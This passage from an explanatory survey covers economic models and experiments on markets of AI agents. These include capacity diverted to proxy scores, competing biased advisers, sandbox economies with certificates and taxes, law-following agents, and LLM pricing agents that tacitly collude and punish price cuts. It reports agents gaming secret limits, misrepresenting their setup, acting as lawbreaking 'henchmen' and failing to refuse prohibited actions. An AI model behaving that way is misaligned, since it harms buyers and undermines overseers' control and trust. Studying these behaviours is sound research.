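| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
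| Share of profit expected to survive | 86% | 18% | 2% |

The agents have the same tastes in all three columns, and only their expectations differ. If they expect most profit to survive, useful work is worth doing, and most profit does survive. If they expect almost none to survive, they pursue the proxy score, which makes the loss nearly certain. The middle equilibrium is unstable because a small error in expectations grows until the economy reaches one of the other two. Danielsson and Uthemann's run-or-stay game had the same structure when traders shared precise information.

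Small changes in the agents' tastes can also have large effects. When ψ is below 0.020, there is an equilibrium with no diversion, so an agent can have a misaligned goal and never act on it. As ψ rises above 0.020, diversion in the good equilibrium grows gradually. At about 0.027 that equilibrium disappears, and only the one with heavy diversion remains.

But the illustration assumes an extreme disaster, in which the common loss destroys 99% of output. Pinter derives a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium:

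ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1

where γ is the exponent on useful AI. The illustration gives 1.70. If the loss destroyed half of output and everything else stayed the same, the result would be 0.86, and the only equilibrium would have about 2% of capacity diverted. The bad equilibrium is a serious possibility only if diversion can cause something close to economic collapse.

### Too much AI, or too little

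Pinter then lets owners decide how much AI capacity to install. Each owner weighs the cost against the firm's extra profit and treats wages and the common risk as given. But when all firms expand together, wages rise and the restraint on diversion weakens. The agents divert part of the new capacity, which makes a common loss more likely and useful work less attractive.

Firms therefore build too much AI. In Pinter's example, they install 1 unit of capacity when people would be best off with about 0.86. The result holds if agents divert some capacity and the risk feedback is weak enough that an expected increase in diversion produces a smaller actual increase. It still holds when owners hire before their agents allocate capacity. Owners then take account of how hiring affects the agents, which removes the part of the problem that comes from wages, but the two parts that come from common risk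 remain.

With two sectors, the conclusion can reverse. For example, a final product might combine software and devices. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Useful work then becomes more valuable to the software agents, and they divert less.

In the numerical version, agents in one sector divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the other only 0.25%. Adding one unit of capacity to the low-diversion sector lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, and a small expansion there raises welfare. Adding one unit to the high-diversion sector raises total diversion by 0.63 units and lowers welfare. Pinter tried 27 combinations of the agents' tastes. Expanding the sector that had little diversion in the original example raised welfare in 25 of them but lowered total diversion in only 14. The effect disappears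 if buyers can easily replace one good with the other.

In the example, a tax on AI capacity therefore raises welfare if it falls on the badly behaved sector and lowers it if it falls on the other. A small equal tax on both sectors raised welfare in all 27 cases, so at least in this model, it is the safer choice for a government that can't tell the sectors apart.

### Paying for better control

In one extension of the model, owners can buy verification to check their agents' work, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for software that doesn't do its job. More verification lowers ψ and therefore diversion, but welfare may not rise if every firm buys more. Useful work expands, wages go up, and each owner gains less than it expected when it took the wage as given. Firms buy slightly too much verification when there is no common risk. With common risk, extra verification also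 makes disasters less likely, and the total effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

Moving money from AI capacity to verification works better. Starting from the firms' own choices, a small shift of this kind raises welfare without changing total spending whenever diversion creates a common risk, provided the feedback is not too strong. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output holds steady while diversion falls. The lower risk then encourages more useful work. This is probably the paper's most practical result for a regulator, because it suggests that safety spending should replace some expansion rather than add to total spending.

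In another extension, one provider directs the agents of many firms. The provider has a reason to encourage diversion, because it lowers its clients' wage bill, and a reason to discourage it, because it endangers all of their profits. Concentration can therefore raise or lower diversion. In a further extension, automation weakens the wage effect but can still reduce diversion because useful AI work becomes more valuable. When the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55% in Pinter's example, diversion drops from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%.

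He also follows an economy over time. A loss shared across households leaves them with less to invest, so AI becomes scarcer and agents use more of it productively. After a 20% loss of income, the probability of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%, then climbs again as households rebuild their capacity.

### Numbers from language models

No one knows how much real agents would divert in such an economy. Pinter asked four language models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, to estimate plausible values for a hypothetical economy of 10,000 software firms, and collected three answers from each. Each of the twelve central answers leads to a single equilibrium, with between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity diverted and a yearly probability of common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%.

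This is very weak evidence that diversion is low, because low diversion was mostly an input to Pinter's equations. He asked the models how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, and their answers implied between 1% and 6.5%. The equations then added at most 0.13 percentage points. The models' answers also differed on what counted as diversion, and the twelve models are not independent sources, since they were probably trained on much of the same text. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply common-loss probabilities of 68% and 83%. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating his model from data on what agents do.

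### Several biased advisers

Pinter leaves out the most familiar form of competition, in which a dissatisfied customer goes elsewhere. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can consult several AI providers, none of which fully shares the user's interests. They prove that competition can still give the user nearly everything a perfectly aligned AI would.

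The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. If u is the value of an outcome to the user and U₁ to Uₖ are its values to the k providers, there must be weights that add up to 1 and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

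The motivating example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own sponsored AI, and each AI values a prescription for its sponsor's drug at 0.3 on top of the benefit to the patient. Every AI is biased, but averaging their valuations adds 0.1 to each drug, which doesn't affect the ranking, so the condition holds exactly, with ε = 0. If one company has no AI in the market, even the best possible average favours the other two drugs, and ε rises to 0.075.

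In equilibrium, no provider would gain by changing its behaviour alone, even by switching to the advice a perfectly aligned AI would give. The proof assumes that this advice leads the user to the same decision whoever gives it, so the result would be the same whichever provider switched, and none of them would gain from it. The user's gain is roughly a weighted average of the providers' gains, so the user wouldn't gain much either and must already be within 2ε of the ideal. In the example with the missing company, 2ε is 0.15.

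This first version requires that an honest adviser could lead the user to the best action. A second allows the user to make some mistakes, but requires that the user report beliefs honestly and that the user's information overlap suitably with that of the providers. In a third, the user evaluates all the providers and then deals only with the best one, as a company might when choosing a supplier. This third version needs no further assumption about who knows what.

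These results depend on competition, because consulting several biased advisers isn't enough if they don't respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's interests are exactly the sum of the two lawyers' interests. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer calls all innocent defendants and half the guilty ones "innocent". The judge then reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, no better than convicting everyone.

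The condition on the providers' goals is the hardest part to check. One justification is that developers all aim for what the user wants and make independent errors. The paper gives a number of providers that would then be sufficient, which is 415 for ten possible actions, ten states of the world, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, especially with well-chosen weights, but nobody has hundreds of independently trained frontier models to choose from. If the models share training data, their errors won't be independent.

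The experiments are encouraging but limited. Collina and colleagues made 100 artificial "providers" by rewording one prompt. The best weighted mixture had 52% less squared error than the best single provider on ethical judgements, and 71% less on film ratings. But for the ethical judgements, the "human" was the same language model with the original prompt. The film ratings came from real people, but there a simple average of the providers did worse than the best single provider. Averaging would have largely cancelled out independent errors, so the providers probably shared a bias. Mixtures also did better in a further test with nine language models and real survey answers, which is better evidence because the models were not copies of one another.

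### What prices don't punish

Neither model deals with collusion. Pinter's firms are too small to influence prices, and the providers in Collina and colleagues' model commit to their behavior once, so they can't punish one another later. An agent that keeps its price at 5.5 because it expects retaliation for undercutting earns money for its owner. It diverts nothing in Pinter's sense, and the prospect of more profit gives it no reason to stop.

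Pinter's common loss is also an endogenous risk in Danielsson and Shin's sense. His bad equilibrium supports the pessimists' case as much as his price discipline supports the optimists'. The two sides therefore disagree about which conditions hold in real markets.

Competition protects buyers only if they have agents that work for them and can see through confusing offers, and if they can leave a bad provider. It must also be hard for sellers' agents to keep prices high together, and some pricing experiments suggest that differences between agents do break collusion. Finally, the leading AI products must have different faults. Experiments on herding test whether this is true among traders.

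Prices can restrain the agents themselves only if an agent that misbehaves loses something it values. An agent that cares about profit does lose when it wastes computing power, but not when the harm falls entirely on other people. The damage from diversion must also stay small enough, or depend little enough on what agents do, that fear of a shared loss doesn't make useful work pointless.

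## The view that the rules of the market and the design of the agents decide the outcome

Supporters of this view think that how dangerous a market of AI agents is depends on its trading rules and on how the agents are designed. A profit-seeking agent may do harm under one set of rules and none under another, and two agents under the same rules may behave differently because their developers trained them differently. Models from both of the other camps give this view some support. In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, stability depends partly on the authorities, and in Pinter's it depends partly on the size of the common loss.

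Supporters of this view disagree about what to change. Some would redesign the marketplace to make harmful behaviour unprofitable. Others would build respect for the law into the agents, so that they refuse to break it even when doing so would be profitable.

### Walls around an agent market

The most detailed plans for the marketplace come from Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The more permeable such an economy is, the more events inside it can affect the human economy, and the other way round. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge without anyone planning it. In practice, this means that agents would join the existing economy, and a crash among them could spread to everyone else.

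No single firm or government controls permeability, because it results from many separate decisions about what agents may do. A shop that refuses orders from agents, for example, loses those orders to a shop that accepts them.

One possible barrier is a separate currency for trade between agents, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, since an agent that books a hotel room has to pay a real hotel. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same group, calls this the leakage problem: every channel that makes the agent economy valuable is also a way for harm to get out. It recommends that people approve actions with real-world effects, but acknowledges that agents might produce far more requests than people could check.

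Tomašev and colleagues would use auctions inside the barriers to share out scarce resources such as computing power. Each user's agent would start with the same budget, so rich users couldn't use their wealth to outbid poor ones. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his "envy test", a division is fair if nobody would swap their own goods and leftover money for someone else's.

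Suppose two users have 100 credits each and want the same holiday room, which is worth 60 credits to the first user and 30 to the second. The first user takes the room and pays the second 20 credits. The first user now has the room and 80 credits, worth 140 in total to them, and prefers that to the second user's 120 credits. The second user prefers 120 credits to the room and 80 credits, which would be worth only 110 to them. Neither user prefers what the other has as long as the payment is between 15 and 30 credits.

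Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding, though, and people without agents get nothing from the auction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Auctions address fairness and would do little to prevent a crash.

### Why safe agents may lose to unsafe ones

Safety checks use computing power and slow an agent down. If buyers can't tell which agents have been checked, careful developers are at a disadvantage to rivals that skip the checks. This is a case of adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof described in the market for used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one, so owners of good cars stop selling.

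Here is an example with made-up numbers for a single job:

| | Unchecked agent | Checked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the finished job to the buyer | 20 | 20 |
| Average loss to the buyer from mistakes | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of running the agent | 10 | 12 |
| Total gain | 5 | 7 |

The checked agent is the better product, and a buyer who could recognise it would pay up to 4 more for it, but a buyer who can't will choose the cheaper one. Competition pushes the price down to 10, so the checked agent's developer loses 2 on every job and either drops the checks or leaves the market.

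Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose safety certificates that let safe agents charge more. In the example, a perfectly reliable certificate would be worthwhile if it cost less than 2 per job. If a share f of certified agents were unchecked, buyers would pay only 4 × (1 − f) extra. Once f passed one half, the premium would no longer cover the cost of the checks, even if the certificate were free. Unchecked agents with certificates would earn the premium without paying for the checks, so f would tend to rise unless certificates were hard to fake. Tomašev and colleagues also admit that the risks of a complex task cannot always be estimated in advance, which makes it harder to know what a certificate should cover.

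Private firms could issue the certificates. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that governments set the required outcomes and license competing private firms to turn them into technical requirements. AI developers would choose among these firms and would have a reason to pick a lenient one, so the scheme would depend heavily on how strictly the government supervised the firms.

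### Charging for harm to others

Buyers pay extra for a certified trading agent only to prevent losses they would bear themselves, not because it's less likely to hurt other people's funds. For that kind of harm, Tomašev and colleagues propose charges (Pigouvian taxes, in economics) on actions that impose costs on others or add to systemic risk.

Their worked example is a shared database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with repetitive summaries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a higher fee the more its new entries resembled existing ones. The fee would be high for an entry that was 95% redundant and low for a new, verifiable fact. They note that some duplication can be useful, so the formula would have to vary with the task.

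Systemic risk is much harder to price. In the earlier example of two indebted funds, one fund's sale forced the other to sell 1.9 of assets. A charge could make the first fund take this into account, but the right amount depends on the second fund's debts. If the second fund had no debts, it wouldn't have to sell anything, and the charge should be far lower. A regulator would need up-to-date data on everyone's borrowing to set the right charge.

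A simpler option is a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on the economist James Tobin's proposed tax on currency trades. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sent 200 messages while haggling would pay 20 cents, and one that sent a million would pay $1,000. A large enough tax could also discourage runs. In the run-or-stay game, charging each trader 1 for running would lower the critical resilience from 0.4 to 0.3. But a tax on trades also falls on traders who buy during a panic, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that it has downsides.

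They would add circuit breakers that slow down particular agents before halting a whole market, and bonds that an agent forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. They warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of the central system that all of this needs.

### Gaps in the rules

One objection is that agents will learn to game rules written in advance. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to keep their bursts of trading just below the limit that triggers a halt. They propose keeping the limit secret and changing it. This would help for a while, but agents that trade all day could estimate the limit from each halt. Honest firms would also struggle to plan around a limit they didn't know.

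A more fundamental reply is that no set of rules can cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares rewards to incomplete contracts, a comparison Hadfield and Koh later used. Contracts have gaps partly because drafting takes time and a court can't verify every detail, and designers of rewards face much the same limits. Filling the gaps with whatever is easy to measure can make things worse, because a strong reward for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

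Human contracts work even though they leave things out, because courts and social norms supply the missing terms. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It trained in an empty room, and now there's a vase in the way. The robot knocks the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either would walk around it. The worker expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed, and would treat "don't break things" as part of the deal.

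The right term depends on the circumstances. If the boxes held medical supplies for an emergency, most people would forgive a broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want agents that can predict what a community would condemn and count it as a loss, rather than agents loaded with a fixed list of norms.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, fills gaps in a similar way. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopping agent told to buy an item for less than $500. It finds one at $425 but buys another at $450 because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with the seller. The agent has followed its instruction, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Unlike software, human agents can also face financial or criminal penalties.

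### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build agents that obey their principals only within the law. Older proposals for law-abiding software involved translating a few rules into code. Language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that are disposed to obey the law in general. The law would impose duties on these agents without giving them rights.

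The alternative is what they call an AI henchman, which serves its principal loyally and breaks the law whenever the principal can expect to gain more than it loses. They point out that human agents have no duty to obey unlawful orders, and that the law doesn't rely on fines alone to control companies. It charters companies only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their own duties.

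Their proposal is more modest than its name suggests. They're unsure which laws agents should follow and how strictly. They think the case for requiring agents to follow laws is strongest when the agents exercise government power, and they leave open when the requirement would be justified for agents in private business.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect some demand for henchmen. A certificate can't fix that, because some buyers would recognise the law-following agent and avoid it, unlike the buyers in the certificate example, who wanted the safer agent but couldn't recognise it. The law would therefore have to require law-following agents or punish the use of henchmen.

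Obedience to the law is also only as useful as the law itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the possibility that large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around rules designed to stop humans from manipulating markets. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software. Two sellers that each keep their price at 5.5 without an agreement might break no law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that agents may eventually help make and enforce the laws that bind them.

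Strict compliance can also cause problems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report concerns that automatic compliance would apply rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected. Designers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. An agent that follows only the wording can exploit a loophole and still count as law-following.

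### Registering agents

These penalties work only if someone can tell whose agent did the damage. Hadfield, who also co-wrote the paper on incomplete contracts, proposes a public register of autonomous agents. As an example, she uses a test suggested by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online within a few months. The agent would have to sign supply contracts, set prices and perhaps hire people, and a supplier it didn't pay would need someone to sue.

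Registration solved a similar problem for companies. A supplier suing a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders, because the public record shows where to send the legal papers. Hadfield would require agents to register in the same way and anyone dealing with them to check that the registration is valid. A regulator could then shut an agent out of the market by revoking its registration. If agents eventually become legal persons that can own property and be sued directly, they would also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

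Registration would help most when one agent breaks a contract or commits fraud. It would help less in a run, where each registered agent may have sold lawfully. Revoking the registration of thousands of agents at once could also leave the market with too few buyers and sellers, which was Brunnermeier's worry about a kill switch.

### The same agent in a different market

Donnat argues in *Governing AI Economic Agency* that regulators who look only at the agent or only at the market will miss systemic risk, because it arises from particular combinations of the two. For example, whether the indebted fund's rounds of selling shrank or grew depended on both the fund's leverage and the price impact of sales in that market.

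Donnat gives the example of an imaginary trading agent at a small financial firm. It plans its own strategies but can trade only shares, within limits that both the firm and the trading platform enforce. Under pressure from competitors, the firm removes its limits and lets the agent use derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. People at the firm still have to sign those contracts. Separately, lawmakers allow automated entities to make binding commitments, and clearing houses begin to accept positions directly from agents. Together, the firm's decisions and the new rules create a danger that neither would have created alone, because the agent can now take on obligations faster than people can follow, with partners who may not know they're dealing with software.

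Donnat would make access to markets depend on verified facts about the agent. An agent with broad freedom to trade several kinds of asset might have to disclose its positions or accept delays in clearing. Verification is the weak point, since Donnat expects that agents may misrepresent how they're set up. The example is hypothetical, and the framework describes an agent's independence only as low, moderate or high, without specifying where a regulator should set the cutoff.

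### Norms or payoffs

Supporters of market rules and supporters of law-following agents disagree most about whether an agent can be expected to accept a norm or only to respond to payoffs. O'Keefe and colleagues connect this to an old debate in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what happens to him if he breaks it. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart described an "internal point of view", from which people accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues think it's enough for developers to make agents that behave as if they accept rules, and they don't claim that software can truly do so.

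The difference matters most when a violation is profitable and hard to detect. In the earlier pricing example, each seller earned 2.25 more per period at the monopoly price than at the Nash price. Suppose the law banned charging the monopoly price and regulators had a 1% chance of catching a seller in any period. A henchman would stop only if the fine were above 225, more than 12 times its competitive profit for the period, while an agent that treated the ban as binding would comply without a fine.

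Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal falls between these positions. Their agent counts a community's disapproval as a loss, which it weighs against its gains, so a large enough profit could still lead it to break the norm.

An agent's norms are hard to check from the outside, because an agent that would break the law for its principal behaves just like a law-following one when it expects to be caught. Current agents may not even appear to follow the law. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that, in tests of scenarios that violated EU law, agents mostly didn't refuse actions that their developers' own policies prohibit.

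Each group adopts part of the other's approach. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep fines and lawsuits, and Tomašev and colleagues would admit only agents that developers had aligned individually. Tomašev and colleagues expect several layers of protection to work well if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. That condition would be hard to meet if the trading agents and their AI overseers ran on the same few models.

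## Whether pricing agents collude or only appear to

In the earlier example, two sellers could both charge 5.5 because each expected the other to punish a price cut. Software agents may learn to sustain high prices this way, or they may charge high prices for reasons unrelated to punishment. Buyers pay the same either way, but a regulator would need a different remedy for each case.

### Two Q-learning sellers

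Most research on this question builds on Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who let two Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. Each seller's product costs 1 to supply. When the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where Aᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25)

A seller that lowers its price attracts customers from its rival and people who would otherwise buy nothing. The 1 in the formula accounts for the second group. Each seller earns 0.223 per period at the Nash price of about 1.47, and 0.338 at the monopoly price of about 1.92. Most later experiments use the same market, so their prices are easy to compare.

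The agents chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period, so each agent's table had 225 rows and 15 columns. They tried many random prices at first and fewer over time. Training ended once neither agent had changed its preferred price in any row for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index:

index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

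On a scale from 0 for competitive sellers to 1 for perfect colluders, the agents scored about 0.85, although they could communicate only through their prices. Profits also stayed high when the sellers had different costs and when more sellers took part.

A high index doesn't show why the price is high, so Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and then both prices gradually climbed back. This looked like punishment followed by forgiveness, and it is the main reason economists took the high prices to be collusion.

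The pattern is easy to reproduce. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 new pairs of agents. When they forced one agent to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the pairs. The average fall was 0.30, roughly the full gap between the rival's usual price and the Nash price. The agent that cut its price gained 0.035 at first, then lost 0.208 over the following periods. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

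It's less clear that real sellers would use such agents. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than 11 years to get through 100,000 periods. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also points out there is no evidence that Q-learning is a particularly common way to set prices.

### Language models with a short instruction

LLM agents don't need years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. In every period, each agent saw its cost, a price ceiling, the notes it had written to itself in the previous period, and up to 100 periods of history, including its rival's prices. It didn't see the demand formula, and its instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

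Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. One also told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability", while the other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

With the reminder about lower prices, the agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. With the warning about profitability, they charged considerably more, and in some runs more than the monopoly price. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with the other instructions answered yes in all 20 tests when Fish and colleagues asked them whether undercutting a competitor sells more.

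Fish and colleagues repeated the warning version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79. The sellers' profits were about 0.43 on the profit index, so the much newer model still priced well above the competitive level. But the result depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were above the Nash price in 76% of runs with the warning and in only 29% with the reminder.

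To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. These effects are small, but they show that the notes influence prices.

The evidence that the agents punish each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent given the profitability warning priced about 0.01 lower in the next period. The effect was about a fifth as large with the other instructions. When the two sellers had different instructions, the one with the reminder about lower prices charged less than its rival and earned more. If the rival was punishing it, the punishment was too mild to remove the advantage of undercutting.

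### German petrol stations

The clearest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu published a study of the stations' profit margins in 2024. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that, where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted software, but not when only one had.

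If the software had only helped stations judge what drivers would pay, a station should have benefited from adopting it alone. Both had to adopt it for either to benefit, which suggests that the programs were reacting to each other. This is what tacit collusion would look like, and it's the strongest reason to take the simulations seriously.

The German results would also fit two programs that had both stopped trying low prices. The stations' records contain the prices they charged, but not how a rival would have responded to a price cut that never happened. The stations also chose when to adopt the software, so something else about those places may have changed at the same time. The software was older than today's language models, so the results can't be applied directly to LLM agents.

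Software may raise prices even without any punishment. Lee also cites field research by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that prices rose for all sellers when some could change their prices faster than others. A slow seller has little to gain from a price cut if a faster rival can match it within the hour.

### Sellers that are not alike

Sellers in the early experiments usually ran the same software with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices persist when the agents differ. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, and set the agents' patience by writing a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 into the prompt.

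| Two sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient LLM agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient LLM agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

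In the theory of tacit collusion, data matter because a seller can punish a rival's price cut only if it notices the cut. In the earlier example, a seller that dropped from the monopoly price to the Nash price gained 2.25 once and lost 2.25 in every later period. If its rival notices the cut only with probability ρ, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + ρ). The minimum is 0.50 if the rival always notices, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one time in ten.

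The theory fits the results less well when sellers differ in patience. An impatient seller doesn't care about future punishment, so one such seller should end the collusion, yet prices stayed 10% above the Nash price. In a typical run, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. According to the demand formula, a seller that cared only about today's profit would charge about 1.55 if its rival charged 1.65. Much of the remaining increase could therefore have occurred without collusion, with one agent keeping its price high and the other charging a little less.

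Model size made almost no difference to the final price, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices before settling near 1.80. The larger model then charged 1.75 and took more of the sales.

They also tried markets with more than two patient sellers. Prices were 36% above 1.47 with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, which suggests that five sellers are nearly enough to restore competition. But 1.47 is the Nash price for two sellers, and the Nash price falls as more sellers enter. The same demand formula gives the right benchmark for each case:

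| Patient sellers | Price reached | Nash price for that number | Monopoly price for that number | Above that Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price. Five sellers still charged well above the competitive price, and the true gap was probably larger than the recorded one, because their prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues recorded only the lowest price in the last period. Adding sellers beyond three made collusion harder, but the experiment doesn't show that five are enough to end it.

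Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini, and differences between agents again lowered the price. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the Nash price, compared with 36% when their patience differed and 42% when their data did. The 57% markup put the price at 2.31, far above the monopoly price. Two sellers that both charged 2.31 would earn only 0.239 each, barely more than in competition. If both charged 2.00, the average with unequal patience, they would earn 0.333 each, almost the full monopoly profit. In this case the differences helped buyers but probably helped the sellers even more.

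Lee tested a different kind of variety by mixing models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Each agent used its company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Four copies of Claude earned profits 79% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, compared with 72% for four copies of Gemini and 24% for four copies of DeepSeek. Four copies of GPT gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

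Mixing the models did not generally lower profits. Compared with single-model markets of the same agents, markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive, while those that included Claude, which tended to follow its rivals' prices down, were less collusive. Only the market with one agent from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The effect of encouraging firms to use different software, a policy Keppo and colleagues suggest, would therefore depend a lot on which software the firms chose.

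In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini led prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Retaliating so rarely does little to hold a cartel together, and the pattern resembles the larger model's steady undercutting in Keppo and colleagues' market. A law that held the price leader responsible would punish the seller that earned the least of the three.

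Prices also depend on how a firm connects a model to its market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. LLM agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents saw only a summary of the market and, every 25 periods, set the odds with which a program would draw each price. These agents moved toward the competitive price against copies of themselves. Firms still have a reason to choose the second arrangement, because using the model much less often costs less.

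When Bichler and colleagues mixed different arrangements, one agent sometimes set a high price that the other learned to undercut. The first agent then cut its price for a while to win back customers before raising it again. They call this "anchor-and-harvest" and avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Prices stay high on average but move so much that a regulator looking for two identical, steady prices could miss the pattern.

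### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Fish and colleagues inferred punishment from how prices moved together. This inference is risky because even a seller that maximizes only today's profit will lower its price somewhat when a rival does. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) developed a more direct test. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes, their histories and future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for a single period, then let both markets continue.

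Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and in the copy one of them cuts its price to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, and Tran and Yu record a response of 1. A seller that only maximises its current profit would have a response of 0.29 to 0.44. Tran and Yu conclude that a rival enforces the high price if its response is larger than such a seller's and the cut loses money.

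Tran and Yu first checked that the test could detect punishment where it was known to exist. Q-learners responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices 1.3 times as much, and the agent that made the first cut lost money. A language model told to punish undercutting lowered its price 1.72 times as much as the original cut.

Next they used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mainly a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, on the same pricing game. Each agent practised against one kind of rival and then played against a copy of itself. The figures here come from one training run of each kind:

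| Rival during training | Price against its own copy | Profit compared with Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Effect on the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | about 1.50 | about the same | 0 | no clear effect |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 times | 0 | gains 0.39 |
| A rival that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.49 times | 1.00 | loses 0.18 |

The last column is in units of one period's Nash profit.

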